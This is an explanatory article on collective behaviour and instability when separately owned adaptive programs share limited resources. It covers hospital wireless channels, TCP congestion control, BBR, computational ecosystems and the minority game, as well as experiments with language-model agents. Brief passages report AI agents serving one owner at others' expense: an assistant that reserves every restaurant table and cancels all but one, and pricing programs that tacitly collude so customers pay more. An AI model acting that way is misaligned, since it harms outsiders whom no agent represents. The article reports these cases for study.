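# Independent adaptive programs competing for shared resources: collective behaviour and instability

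## What happens when separately owned programs share a limited resource

Computer programs that act for different owners often use the same network, market or radio channel. Each program adjusts to conditions the others create, and nobody designs the overall result. Sometimes the programs settle into orderly sharing, but sometimes their use of the resource swings up and down, service collapses, or prices stay too high. Researchers have studied these outcomes since the 1980s, at first with very simple programs and more recently with programs built on large language models.

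In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, the physicist Neil Johnson (2026) describes a hospital ward where monitors, infusion pumps and ventilators from different manufacturers share one wireless channel for patient data. Each device decides alone, moment by moment, whether to transmit. If too many transmit at once, critical alerts arrive late or not at all. Johnson rules out a central coordinator because the devices have modest hardware and finite batteries, and because the link to a coordinator could be slow, fail or come under attack.

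Wireless crowding is much older than AI devices like Johnson's. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, treated it as a safety matter in *Radio Frequency Wireless Technology in Medical Devices* (2013). Wireless systems compete for simultaneous access to limited radio spectrum, which can delay or block signals, including high-priority alarms. Many medical devices operate without a licence in busy bands such as the one around 2.4 GHz, where they have to accept interference from the band's primary users, according to the FDA's *Wireless Medical Devices* page.

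### What defines the subject

An agent is a program that chooses actions for its owner without asking each time. The ward has four features that together define the subject.

- **Different owners.** The hospital may have bought every machine, but each manufacturer wrote its own device's program and only that manufacturer can change it. What matters is who controls the behaviour.
- **No central scheduler.** Nobody hands out turns. Often nobody could: *Distributed Scheme for Interference Mitigation of Coexisting WBANs Using Latin Rectangles* (2016) considers patients who wear networks of body sensors and walk around a hospital hall, and judges coordination between the networks very hard to achieve because their movements are so irregular.
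- **A resource that one agent's use takes from the others.** *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) gives the usual definition of a common-pool resource: several users draw on a limited supply, and each withdrawal reduces what remains for the rest. A web page that a million programs can read without slowing down doesn't qualify.
- **Behaviour that changes with results.** A device that fails to get its data through does something different next time, and that alters conditions for its neighbours.

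The problem is easier when any of these is missing. For example, US hospitals can get much of what a scheduler would provide by moving patient monitors to a band reserved for medical telemetry. The FDA's *About wireless medical telemetry* explains that a frequency coordinator for this band keeps records that help users avoid conflicts.

A company that owns all ten thousand servers in a distributed system can give them the same objective and install whatever scheduler it likes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a long survey of how groups of AI agents fail, similarly distinguishes agents that serve one "principal" from agents that serve many. Agents with one principal can still get in each other's way, but none of them has a motive to mislead the others, so one can announce its plan and the rest can plan around it. This no longer holds when there are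 many principals. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town and later cancel all but one, which suits only its user. There are also fewer practical remedies. For example, a fix that requires every agent to use the same learning method is of little use when rival firms build the agents.

### Three speeds of adapting

The fastest way to adapt is to follow a fixed rule that reacts to conditions. Wi-Fi equipment listens to the channel before transmitting, and if it detects another signal, it backs off, waiting before it tries again. This rule works only as well as the equipment can detect other signals. *Enabling WLAN and WPAN Coexistence via Cross-Technology Communication* reports that Wi-Fi cannot detect the signals of a common standard for low-power sensors, because the two differ in bandwidth and transmission power. The Wi-Fi device therefore treats the channel as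 empty and transmits at the same time as the sensor.

Learning during operation is slower. The agent tracks how its choices turned out and changes the rule itself. A monitor might record which of several channels let its data through and come to favour that one. Hammond and colleagues describe the difference mathematically. In a group of non-adaptive agents, only the actions and the state of the environment change over time. With adaptive agents, the strategies change as well, at a pace that depends on settings such as the learning rate, which is how strongly an agent changes its behaviour in response to its latest results.

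Owners can also do the adapting, which is slower still. They drop agents that do badly, copy ones that do well and install new versions. The survey uses the term "intensity of selection", from evolutionary game theory, for the speed at which successful behaviour spreads, whether agents learn it from their peers or users and developers replace one agent with another. A program that learns nothing by itself is therefore still an adaptive agent if its maker revises it based on experience.

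Owners judge an agent by what it does for them, so they have no reason to replace one that scores well, even if it harms the group. Johnson found agents with high individual scores in simulated populations that overloaded the resource in more than 90% of rounds.

### Equilibrium, delay and overshoot

Agents can be in equilibrium, a state in which none gains by changing its behaviour alone, and still waste capacity. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment in which nine language-model agents, each with one job, choose between a server that can complete six jobs per round and another that can complete two. If all nine pick the large server, six jobs get done and the small server stands idle. This is not an equilibrium, because any single agent could raise its chance of success from 6/9 to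 certainty by switching. If the agents know the capacities and all choose in the same way, the equilibrium is for each to pick the large server with probability 0.81, which makes the odds of success equal on both servers. The group then completes 7.29 jobs on average, while a scheduler could complete eight.

The programs may never settle into a steady state. The most common reason is delay. In Nonprofit Quarterly's *Places to intervene in a system*, the systems analyst Donella Meadows recalls a London hotel shower whose water took at least a minute to respond to the tap. She kept adjusting the tap before her last change had taken effect, so the water swung from hot to cold and back.

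In a numerical example of the same effect, a group of programs places a demand of 120 on a channel with a capacity of 100. Each round, the group changes its demand by the whole gap between demand and capacity in the latest report. If the report is current, demand falls to 100 in the next round and stays there. If the report is one round late, demand falls from 120 to 100, but the report still shows 120, so the programs cut again, to 80. Demand repeats the sequence 120, 120, 100, 80, 80, 100. This is a limit cycle, a repeating pattern of swings that does not settle.

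Lowering the learning rate makes the swings shrink. If the programs close only half of the reported gap each round, demand dips to 95, rises slightly above 100 and then converges on capacity. Closing one and a half times the gap makes each swing larger than the last, until something fails or demand reaches zero.

Whether demand settles depends on the agents' combined response, which no single agent controls. One agent that closes a fifth of the gap each round would, on its own, bring demand down smoothly even with the late report, so its owner could test it in isolation and find nothing wrong. But when ten such agents read the same report, their combined correction is twice the size of the gap, and the swings in demand grow.

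Real agents do overshoot like this. In another run by Ezaki and colleagues, sixteen agents saw how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All sixteen went to the large server, which took six. The other ten moved to the idle small server, which took two, and the remaining eight moved back. All twelve groups followed this sequence. The agents needed four rounds to finish the sixteen jobs, which a scheduler could have finished in two. They finished sooner when the experimenters hid the counts.

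In the copy of her essay kept by the AYE Conference, Meadows writes that a delay that is too long causes swings that die out, persist or explode, depending on how excessive the delay is, and at the extreme causes chaos. Chaotic motion follows fixed rules but never repeats, and tiny initial differences grow, so even someone who knows the rules exactly cannot predict it beyond a short horizon. The proportional rule above is too simple to produce chaos, but mathematicians have found it in many learning rules that are not much more complicated.

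### The random baseline

A useful way to judge how well a group of agents shares a resource is to compare it with agents that have no intelligence at all. Suppose there are N agents and a capacity of C, the amount of the resource that can be in use at once before service degrades. In the random baseline, each agent independently requests one unit with probability C/N, so average demand is N × C/N = C, the capacity. Mori and Johnson (2026) work out this baseline for small groups in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*.

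With three agents and a capacity of 1, each requests with probability 1/3. The chance that nobody requests is (2/3)³ = 8/27. The chance that exactly one does is 3 × (1/3) × (2/3)² = 12/27. Overload, when total demand exceeds capacity, has the remaining probability of 7/27, or 25.9%.

With four agents and a capacity of 2, each requests with probability 1/2, which makes all 16 patterns of requests equally likely. Four of them contain three requests and one contains four. Overload therefore has probability 5/16, or 31.25%.

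These figures are higher than one might guess for agents whose average demand exactly matches capacity. Recent experiments use them as the baseline for language-model agents to beat, but Mori and Johnson make clear that they aren't the best attainable. Requesting less often reduces overload. If each of the three agents requests with probability 1/5, overload drops to about 10%, but the resource sits idle 51% of the time instead of 30%.

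The baseline does not maximise the agents' own scores either. In the game Mori and Johnson use, an agent wins a round if it requests and there is room, or if it holds back and there is overload. For three agents and a capacity of 1, the expected number of winners is 3p(1 − p), where p is each agent's probability of requesting. This is largest at p = 1/2, where the system overloads half the time.

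### Why acting alike makes things worse

The baseline assumes that agents choose independently. Correlated behaviour means agents acting alike at the same time because they share signals, methods or underlying models. Hammond and colleagues are particularly worried about shared models, because a few leading AI models could end up making the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents. Herding is the narrower case in which agents follow one another.

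Correlation leaves average demand where it was. Each agent still requests with probability p, so the average is still Np, however the requests line up in time. The variance, which measures how widely demand scatters around that average, does change. A single agent's request, counted as 1 or 0, has variance p(1 − p). The variance of the total is the sum of the N individual variances plus a covariance term for every ordered pair of agents. There are N(N − 1) such pairs, and if each has correlation ρ, each term equals ρp(1 − p). Adding up gives

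Variance of demand = Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The bracket grows with the size of the group. Among 100 agents, a correlation of just 0.05, which would be hard to notice in any one pair, makes the variance almost six times as large as it would be if they acted independently. Negative correlation reduces the variance. If four agents take turns so that exactly two request in every round, the variance is zero.

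The table compares independent agents with perfectly correlated ones, which either all request the resource or all hold back. "Average excess" is the demand above capacity, averaged over all rounds.

| Agents, capacity | Average demand | Variance: independent / correlated | Chance of overload: independent / correlated | Average excess: independent / correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 1 | 0.67 / 2 | 25.9% / 33.3% | 0.30 / 0.67 |
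| 4, 2 | 2 | 1 / 4 | 31.25% / 50% | 0.38 / 1 |
| 10, 1 | 1 | 0.9 / 9 | 26.4% / 10% | 0.35 / 0.9 |

Mori and Johnson's argument that a wider scatter makes overload more likely holds for the small groups they tested, but not in general. In the last row, ten perfectly correlated agents overload a single slot less often than ten independent ones do, but when they overload it, all ten arrive together. The average excess rises in every row, and average idle capacity rises by the same amount, because average demand still equals capacity.

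An experiment by Ezaki and colleagues gives direct evidence that it can matter whether agents make the same choices at the same time, even when how often they make each choice hardly changes. Each agent in the nine-job task received a random number with no instruction for using it. When all nine members of a group saw the same number, groups running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol completed 5.12 jobs on average. When each member saw a different number, they completed 7.25. The share of requests going to the large server was almost identical, at 160 of 216 in one condition and 158 of 216 in the other. The agents could not see each other's choices, so the correlation between them did not come from herding.

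### What counts as a bad result

Overload is the most visible failure. In the ward it means colliding transmissions and a late alarm.

Waste from too much caution is easier to miss. Agents that have met congestion, or whose instructions make them cautious, may hold back while capacity sits idle. Some of the agents that Mori and Johnson label "Conservative" went 100 rounds without obtaining the resource. A ventilator that never transmits causes no congestion and triggers no overload warning, but the nurse at the central desk receives nothing from it.

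A group of programs can also settle into a stable result that harms outsiders. Hammond and colleagues describe collusion as cooperation between some parties at the expense of others. In a market, programs that compete for the same customers may reach tacit collusion, in which prices or profits stay above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. These prices can be steady, and they are an equilibrium if no seller gains by cutting its price alone. The customers, whom none of the programs represents, pay more as a result.

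## Internet congestion and the first models of computational ecosystems, from 1986

Overload became a serious problem on the internet in October 1986. Computers send their data in packets, which are forwarded by gateways, the machines that join one network to another. A gateway queues packets that arrive faster than it can forward them, and drops new arrivals when the queue is full. The sending program usually follows the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) and sends the data again if the receiver does not acknowledge it before a timer runs out.

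The first of a series of "congestion collapses" hit the connection between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, which are 400 yards apart. Jacobson (1988) reports in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* that throughput fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. A page of 2,000 characters, which had taken half a second to arrive, now took almost seven minutes.

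Much of the trouble came from the retransmission timers. The TCP specification suggested waiting twice the average round-trip time before resending a packet, but as a network fills up, round trips become longer and much less regular. Jacobson calculates that at 75% of capacity, round-trip times vary by a factor of sixteen, while a timer set to twice the average works only at loads up to 30%. Above that, senders repeat packets that are still waiting in a queue. The duplicates lengthen the queue, so more timers expire and senders produce more duplicates. Total traffic rises while the amount of useful data delivered falls.

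Resending a lost packet is sensible, and one sender that does it too eagerly does little damage on an idle network. Even so, in one of Jacobson's recordings, a workstation used only 35% of the available bandwidth for new data and sent one part of the file five times. In a November 1988 revision of the paper, Jacobson and Karels write that gateways were by then commonly dropping 10% of incoming packets. They put much of the blame on how programmers had implemented the protocols rather than on the protocols themselves.

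### Jacobson's remedy

Jacobson and his collaborator Michael Karels started from a principle they called conservation of packets. Once a connection is running steadily, it should put a new packet into the network only when an old one has left. An acknowledgement from the receiver signals that a packet has left. Acknowledgements come back at the pace of the slowest link on the path, so a sender that releases one packet per acknowledgement matches that pace without measuring it. The sender also keeps a "window", a limit on how many packets can be unacknowledged at once.

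A new connection has no acknowledgements to pace it. Under the old software, a computer on a fast local network could start with a burst of eight packets at 200 times the speed of the long-distance line. Jacobson's "slow start" sets the window to one packet and raises it by one for each acknowledgement, so the window doubles every round trip. In a short test on a path that could carry 20 kilobytes per second, slow start raised useful throughput from 7 to 16 kilobytes per second, and a longer test would have brought it close to 20.

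The second change was to the timers. The new software tracks how much round-trip times vary as well as their average, and waits longer before resending a packet when they vary more. If the resent packet is also lost, the sender increases the wait exponentially before each further attempt.

With better timers, a missing acknowledgement almost always means a lost packet. Damage in transit destroys less than 1% of packets on most paths, so a loss probably means that a queue somewhere is full. The sender therefore halves its window after a loss. Otherwise it adds about one packet to the window per round trip, because the network doesn't signal when capacity is free, so the sender can find out only by trying. This scheme is called additive increase with multiplicative decrease, and Jacobson took it from Raj Jain and colleagues, who had proposed it a year earlier.

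The increase has to be gentler than the decrease because a network is easy to overload and slow to recover. A queue shrinks only while packets arrive more slowly than they leave. Jacobson warns that if senders also increased their windows by a percentage, they would overshoot repeatedly and traffic would swing wildly. He calls his argument for halving "handwaving" and says that the one-packet increase is almost certainly too large.

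He tested the software with four machines that each sent a megabyte over a shared link that could carry 25 kilobytes per second. Under the old rules, the machines sent about 25% more than the link could carry, and 4,000 of their 11,000 packets were repeats. One connection got 8 kilobytes per second, two got 5 each and one got 0.5. Needless duplicates used about a quarter of the link's capacity. Under the new rules, only 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats. Total traffic rose and fell by smaller and smaller amounts for about 20 seconds, then stayed at the link's capacity.

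### Why two senders drift towards equal shares

Suppose two senders share a path with room for 100 packets. Whenever their windows add up to 100, each loses a packet and halves its window. Then each adds one packet per round trip until the next loss, 25 round trips later.

| Moment | Sender A | Sender B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First loss | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| After halving | 40 | 10 | 30 |
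| Second loss | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| After halving | 32.5 | 17.5 | 15 |
| Third loss | 57.5 | 42.5 | 15 |
| After halving | 28.75 | 21.25 | 7.5 |
| Fourth loss | 53.75 | 46.25 | 7.5 |

Adding the same amount to both windows leaves the difference between them unchanged, and halving both windows halves it. Other combinations don't have this effect. If the senders doubled their windows instead of adding to them, A's window would always be four times the size of B's. If they subtracted a fixed number after a loss instead of halving, A's window would always be 60 packets larger than B's.

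Total demand follows a limit cycle, repeatedly climbing to 100 and falling back to 50. Jacobson argues that this wastes little capacity, because packet loss occurs only after a long queue has formed, and that queue keeps the link busy while the senders transmit less.

Dah-Ming Chiu and Jain supplied the theory behind the scheme. In *Extended Analysis of Binary Adjustment Algorithms*, Gorinsky and Vin (2002) summarise the result, which is that Chiu and Jain's rule reaches fair shares faster than any other stable linear rule. They add that this result rests on the unrealistic assumption that all senders get the same feedback at the same time. The table makes the same assumption, but it did not hold in Jacobson's test. Two connections ended up with 8 kilobytes per second and the other two with 4.5, because the slower pair's receivers acknowledged packets in batches. Their senders then transmitted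 in bursts and lost packets more than three times as often.

### Senders that ignore the rules

The remedy works only if senders comply, and the network of 1988 could not force them to. Suppose A and B each have 50 packets in the example above, and B's owner removes the instruction to halve. After the first loss A drops to 25, and both then grow until the path is full again, at 37.5 for A and 62.5 for B. After two more rounds of loss and growth, A has 21 and B has 79, so B's owner gains from the change. If A's owner does the same, neither sender slows down and the queue stays full. An owner can also get a larger share with unmodified software by opening several connections at once.

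Jacobson recognised part of this problem. He wrote that senders can keep total traffic within capacity, but that only gateways have enough information about the traffic to ensure fair shares. He hoped that gateways would eventually drop most of the packets from any machine that took too much.

In *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* (2002), Akella, Seshan and colleagues used game theory to study whether the internet would survive if every sender were selfish. In their "TCP game", each sender chooses how fast to increase its sending rate and how sharply to cut it back, and tries to get as much throughput as it can. The equilibria were reasonably efficient with the TCP software and simple queues of earlier years, but very inefficient with newer software that recovers from losses more easily.

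The likely reason is that the older software penalized senders that pushed too hard. Akella, Seshan and colleagues (2002) point out in *Exploring Congestion Control* that it often stopped and waited for a timer when it lost more than a few packets, so an aggressive sender soon had to pause. Better loss recovery helped each connection but removed that penalty. Akella and colleagues also found that routers could restore efficiency with a simple rule for dropping packets, without keeping records on individual connections.

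Shenker, in *Making Greed Work in Networks*, had reached a similar view by assuming that users are selfish and that an administrator controls only the switches. In his model, the result of selfish behaviour depends crucially on the rule switches use to serve packets. If a switch serves packets in order of arrival, a user who sends more packets gets a larger share of the capacity, but if it takes one packet from each user in turn, extra packets mostly wait behind the same user's earlier ones.

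### BBR and CUBIC on the same link

Shares can also become very unequal when nobody is trying to cheat. CUBIC, a widely used successor to Jacobson's scheme, still slows down when a packet is lost. BBR, which Google introduced in 2016, instead sets its sending rate by estimating how fast the path delivers data and how short a round trip can be. Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues report in *Modeling BBR’s Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control* that by 2019 BBR was the default for YouTube, which accounted for more than 11% of internet traffic.

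Conference slides by Ware and colleagues show an early test in which one BBR connection and one CUBIC connection shared a 10-megabit link and a long queue. BBR took 40%, less than an equal share, so it looked harmless. But one BBR connection also took about 40% when it competed with sixteen CUBIC connections. Those sixteen averaged less than 4% each, so the BBR connection got more than ten times as much as the average CUBIC connection.

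*Modelling BBR's interactions with loss-based congestion control* (2020), an article for APNIC, the internet address registry of the Asia-Pacific region, explains how BBR shares a link with CUBIC connections. BBR is supposed to send at the rate it has measured, but when it competes with other connections, a cap on its unacknowledged data limits it instead. CUBIC connections fill the queue until they lose packets, then slow down. BBR's first version largely ignores such losses and keeps adding data until it reaches the cap. The cap depends on BBR's estimates of the path, so BBR's share does not shrink when more CUBIC connections arrive.

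By 2025, BBR carried roughly 40% of internet traffic by volume. Tests that year confirmed the 2019 model for the first version of BBR, especially when it competed with a single loss-based connection. The third version clearly departed from the predictions of existing models, so the 40% share of link capacity predicted by the 2019 model may not hold for current BBR.

There is no theoretical reason to expect that controllers that work well with others of the same type will also work well with different types. Standard models of congestion control assume that all senders respond to the same signal. A Caltech thesis, *Heterogeneous Congestion Control Protocols*, drops that assumption and finds very different and potentially much more complicated behaviour.

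### The Huberman and Hogg model

While network engineers were repairing TCP, the physicists Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg of the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center were working on a more general problem. Programs had begun to move between workstations, printers and servers in search of resources. They had no central scheduler and made choices using imperfect and delayed information. In a short article, *The Ecology of Computation*, Huberman compared them to "agents in a biological community". He and Hogg called such a system a computational ecosystem and published a mathematical model of it in 1988.

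The simplest version has a large number of agents and two resources. Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, write it as

df/dt = −α(f − ρ)

ρ = ½ × [1 + erf((G₁ − G₂) / 2σ)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- **f** is the fraction of agents that are using resource 1, and df/dt is how fast this fraction changes.
- **α** is the rate at which each agent reconsiders its choice. The average time between two decisions is 1/α.
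- **ρ** is the probability that an agent which reconsiders will prefer resource 1.
- **G₁ and G₂** are the payoffs from the two resources, such as the speed at which a task gets done. Both depend on how many agents use the resource.
- **σ** is the uncertainty. Each agent perceives a payoff with a random error, and σ is the standard deviation of that error.
- **erf** is the error function, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. It makes ρ equal to ½ when the payoffs are the same and moves it towards 1 as resource 1 becomes better.
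- **τ** is the delay. Agents at time t see the payoffs as they were at time t − τ, so ρ depends on the old value of f.

In the first equation, f, the fraction of agents using resource 1, moves towards the fraction of reconsidering agents that would choose it. For example, if 60% would choose resource 1 and only 50% are using it, f rises.

In their lecture for Nadel and Stein's *1992 Lectures in Complex Systems* (1993), Huberman and Hogg use the payoffs G₁ = 4 + 7f − 5.333f² for resource 1 and G₂ = 4 + 3f for resource 2, where f is the fraction of agents using resource 1. The payoff from resource 1 rises as agents join it, perhaps because they share partial results, until about two thirds of them are using it, and then crowding lowers it. The payoff from resource 2 falls as more agents use it. When 75% of the agents use resource 1, both resources yield 6.25, which is also the best average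 that a central controller could achieve. If 90% use resource 1, they get 5.98 each and the others get 6.70.

When there is no delay and σ = 0.25, the share of agents using resource 1 settles at about 70%. It stays below 75% because errors in perception push the agents towards an even split.

When information is delayed, agents overshoot, as in the earlier channel example. If the delay is short, the swings die out. Linearising the equation around the steady state shows that, for these payoffs, the swings persist once the delay reaches about 0.57/α, a little more than half the average time between an agent's decisions. Beyond this point usage follows a limit cycle, and at still longer delays it becomes chaotic. Youssefmir and Huberman describe chaos in a population where nearly all agents act on information five times as old as the average interval between decisions. The system then spends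 little time near the best allocation.

In the equation, delay matters only in proportion to how often agents decide, so making them reconsider half as often stabilises the system as much as halving the delay. Errors can also help. If σ rises from 0.25 to 1, agents respond less sharply to differences in payoff, and the steady state becomes stable however long the delay is. About 62% of agents then use resource 1, and the average payoff is 6.13, only 2% below the best possible.

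The equation describes an infinitely large population, so groups of individual agents might not have behaved the same way. Jeffrey Kephart, Hogg and Huberman simulated such groups in 1989. Billard (2013) reports in *Learning in Multi-Level Stochastic Games with Delayed Information* that their results agreed with the equation. Billard explains that researchers have to compare the simulations with the equation run by run, because the swings in different runs drift out of step and an average over many runs looks steady even when every run oscillates.

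Simulations also produced a new behaviour, which Huberman and Hogg describe in their lecture as chaos caused by overly clever decision procedures. Billard obtained the same sequence with a different decision rule, in which two agents gradually become more likely to choose actions that have worked well. In one of his games the predicted swings died out at a delay of 100 and persisted at 150, and in another a very long delay led to chaos.

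This is good evidence that the result does not depend on one equation or on assuming infinitely many agents, but weaker evidence about real computer networks, because the theorists chose the simulated agents' decision rules and delays.

### Calming the system with rewards

Huberman and Hogg also looked for a way to prevent chaos without a central controller. Their method, published in *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991), increases the proportion of agents that follow successful strategies.

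In one version, a strategy is a choice of how old the information should be. Some agents use the latest report and others use older ones. At a rate γ, each agent reconsiders its strategy, and the probability that it picks strategy s is

η = (total payoff of agents that use s) / (total payoff of all agents)

Suppose 10% of the agents use a certain delay and earn 12% of the total payoff. Then 12% of the agents that reconsider will choose this delay, so the group using it will grow.

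Youssefmir and Huberman solved the equations for 100 strategies, with delays from 5 to 45 time units and an average of one decision per time unit. At the start, 99% of the agents used the shortest delay. Usage was chaotic, then became steady because the agents' delays had become more varied. Their information was no fresher, since nobody could use a delay shorter than 5. As long as almost all agents use the same report, they move together. An agent with suitably older information moves at a different time, finds the emptier resource and earns more, so others adopt its delay. As the delays spread out, the agents' movements increasingly cancel out.

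In simulations of 5,000 individual agents, however, Youssefmir and Huberman saw long quiet periods broken by sudden bursts of instability. When usage is steady, old and new reports of it are the same, so all strategies perform equally well and the rewards favour none of them. The mix of strategies then drifts at random. Eventually it reaches a point where the agents' movements no longer cancel out, and the swings return. The swings make some strategies more successful than others again, and the rewards restore stability.

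Changing how fast agents switch replaces one problem with another. In a simulation with 2,000 agents and delays of 0, 3 and 5, slow switching made bursts rare but long, and fast switching made them short but frequent. Larger populations also improve safety less than one would expect.

The method also requires that a stable mix exist among the available strategies, and Hogg and Huberman calculated a minimum diversity below which the rewards cannot work. The rewards also have to reflect current results. In their lecture, Hogg and Huberman caution that rewarding average past performance could lead to very different behaviour. An owner who reviews an agent every few months and then replaces it is rewarding average past performance, so the result may not apply to this slow form of adapting.

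A stable result is not necessarily a good one. In the example above, the group does best at the point where the two resources give equal payoffs, but only because of how the payoffs were chosen. *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems* (Hogg, 1995) shows that agents can fail to sustain a common good even in a system designed for a single overall goal. This can result from conflicting incentives or a lack of information.

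### Markets for computing

The 1988 book that contained the Huberman and Hogg model also included *Markets and Computation*, a proposal by Mark Miller and Eric Drexler. They argued that markets suit systems in which software serves different owners with different goals. They held that economic principles apply to decision-makers in general, including programs. They stressed that markets need rules that make cooperation worthwhile, such as those that suppress force and protect trademarks.

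A price summarises demand, so each program can respond to it without knowing anything about the other programs. Huberman and Hogg's lecture gives the example of database searches running on a network where some machines have special hardware for numerical work. The searches don't need this hardware, so they spread evenly over all the machines. When numerical tasks arrive, they bid up the price of the special machines, and the searches move to the others. Nobody has to rewrite the search programs or a central scheduler.

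Huberman, Hogg and colleagues built such a market, Spawn, in which programs bid for time on idle workstations. In a trial with four tasks and nine machines of two types, prices fluctuated around a rough equilibrium, and the ratio between the two types' prices closely matched the ratio between their speeds. In another trial, an urgent task with a large budget outbid the others and briefly took over much of the network. According to the lecture, a central scheduler could have managed networks this small adequately.

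Many people were reluctant to let strangers' programs run on their machines, and those who seldom needed extra computing had no use for the artificial money they earned. Huberman and Hogg concluded that such a market would need real money, and therefore much better security. Markets can also be unstable, and later simulations of software sellers produced price wars. Huberman and Hogg expected more sophisticated buyers to cause trouble too, because programs that try to anticipate future loads and secure more resources for themselves can destabilise the whole system.

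## The El Farol problem and the minority game: predicting a crowd that is also predicting, 1994 to 2005

A program that tries to anticipate future loads has to predict other programs that are doing the same. The economist Brian Arthur turned this difficulty into a puzzle about El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe with Irish music on Thursday nights. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagines 100 people who each decide every week whether to go, without consulting each other and knowing only how many came in past weeks. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 turn up.

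Any forecast that everyone shares turns out to be wrong, because they all act on it in the same way. If all 100 people expect a crowd of 40, they all go and the bar is packed. If they all expect 80, they stay at home and it is empty. A cleverer forecasting method doesn't help, because its forecast would also be wrong once everyone used it. Arthur later compared the problem to the liar's paradox, in *The El Farol Bar Problem*.

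The random baseline, in which everybody goes with probability 0.6, does not have this defect. But Chakraborti, Challet and colleagues point out in *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (2013) that customers cannot work out this probability, because they can count the seats in the bar but not the people who might want to come.

### Arthur's simulation

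Arthur created several dozen simple forecasting rules and gave each simulated agent a random set of them, for example 6, 12 or 23. If attendance over the last five weeks was 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35, the rule "the same as last week" predicts 35, so an agent using it goes. The rule "the same as five weeks ago" predicts 76, so an agent using that one stays at home. Each agent tracked the accuracy of all its rules and acted on whichever was currently the most accurate.

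Average attendance always converged to 60. Attendance still varied from week to week, but no regular cycle lasted, because agents whose rules detected a cycle acted on it and so removed it. On average, 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 people and 60% predicted fewer, although the agents kept changing which rules they used. Arthur explains this balance by feedback. If 70% of the rules in use predicted a crowd for a long time, only about 30 people would come. Rules that predicted about 30 would then be the most accurate, and agents would switch to them.

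According to Chakraborti and colleagues, researchers later realised that the average attendance of 60 came from the unbiased set of rules Arthur had used, and that other sets can do worse. Arthur himself mentioned the extreme case, in which every rule predicts fewer than 60 and all 100 agents go every week. He also expected that more intelligent forecasters would not change the results in any important way, and researchers such as Mori and Johnson have since studied this question using language models.

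An average of 60 also says little about how well the agents share the bar, because attendance can still swing widely around it.

### The rules of the minority game

Challet and Zhang, in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (1997), simplified the bar problem to a game with two equal sides, which made the fluctuations easier to study. In each round, an odd number of agents, N, choose between side A and side B, and those on the less crowded side each win a point. The agents see which side won in each of the last m rounds, but not how many agents chose it, so there are 2^m possible histories.

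A strategy is a table with a choice for every history. If m = 2, one strategy might be to choose B after AA, A after AB, A after BA and B after BB. There are 16 possible strategies for m = 2, 256 for m = 3 and about 4.3 billion for m = 5. Before the first round, each agent draws a few strategies at random, usually two, and keeps them for the whole game. After each round, it gives a "virtual" point to each of its strategies that would have picked the winning side, including those it did not use. It always plays the strategy with the most virtual points and tosses a coin if they tie.

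Here is one round with five agents and m = 2. A won two rounds ago and B won the last round, so every agent looks up its choice for the history AB.

| Agent | First strategy | Second strategy | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 points, A | 1 point, B | A |
| 2 | 2 points, A | 4 points, A | A |
| 3 | 2 points, B | 3 points, A | A |
| 4 | 4 points, B | 2 points, A | B |
| 5 | 3 points, B | 1 point, B | B |

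Three agents choose A and two choose B, so agents 4 and 5 win. Every strategy that prescribed B gains a virtual point. Agent 3's strategies are now tied at 3 points each, and the history for the next round is BB.

Agent 3's first strategy should not have gained a point, because if agent 3 had used it, three agents would have been on side B and A would have won. Kets (2007), in *The minority game*, explains that this error makes unused strategies look systematically better than those in use, and that the bias matters even in very large populations.

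### Herding, coordination and the return to chance

If each of N agents chose a side by tossing a coin, the number on side A would have a variance of N/4. For 101 agents, this is a standard deviation of about 5. Larger fluctuations mean smaller minorities, and so fewer winners.

In *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, Savit, Manuca and Riolo simulated 101 agents with two strategies each and ran the game 32 times for each memory length. With short memories, the fluctuations were much larger than coin-tossing would produce. As memory became longer, they fell well below the coin-tossing level, reached a minimum at a memory length of m = 6, and then slowly rose back towards that level.

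When Savit and colleagues also varied the number of agents, they found that the variance per agent depended almost entirely on the ratio of possible histories to agents, 2^m/N. A population twice as large therefore needs one more round of memory to behave the same way. The table gives simulation results for 95 agents, taken from *The Interactive Minority Game* (Laureti, Ruch and colleagues, 2003).

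| Memory, m | Possible histories | Histories per agent | Variance compared with coin-tossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.04 | 7.58 times |
| 3 | 8 | 0.08 | 3.71 times |
| 4 | 16 | 0.17 | 1.46 times |
| 6 | 64 | 0.67 | 0.25 times |

The behaviour changes at a critical ratio, which Savit and colleagues put at about 0.5 in their simulations. Physicists later solved the game for infinitely many agents, using the mathematics of disordered materials, and got 0.3374 for two strategies per agent. *Non-equilibrium statistical mechanics of Minority Games* confirms this value by a different method. The two figures are compatible because the minimum lies at a higher ratio in small populations. For 101 agents, 0.3374 corresponds to 34 histories, just above the 32 that a memory of five rounds allows. The critical ratio rises with the number of strategies per agent. Kets gives the approximation s/2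 − 0.66 for s strategies, which is 0.84 for three.

The agents herd below the critical ratio, although none can see what the others are doing. Savit and colleagues attribute this to how agents respond when a history recurs. The first time a history appears, the agents have no reason to prefer either side, so they split almost evenly. If A wins narrowly, every strategy that prescribed A for this history gains a point. The next time the history appears, agents tend to use those strategies, and an agent chooses B only if both its strategies prescribe B, which is true of one agent in four. About 75% therefore choose A and lose. The strategies that prescribed B then gain a point, which restores the balance, so the third occurrence is close to an even split again.

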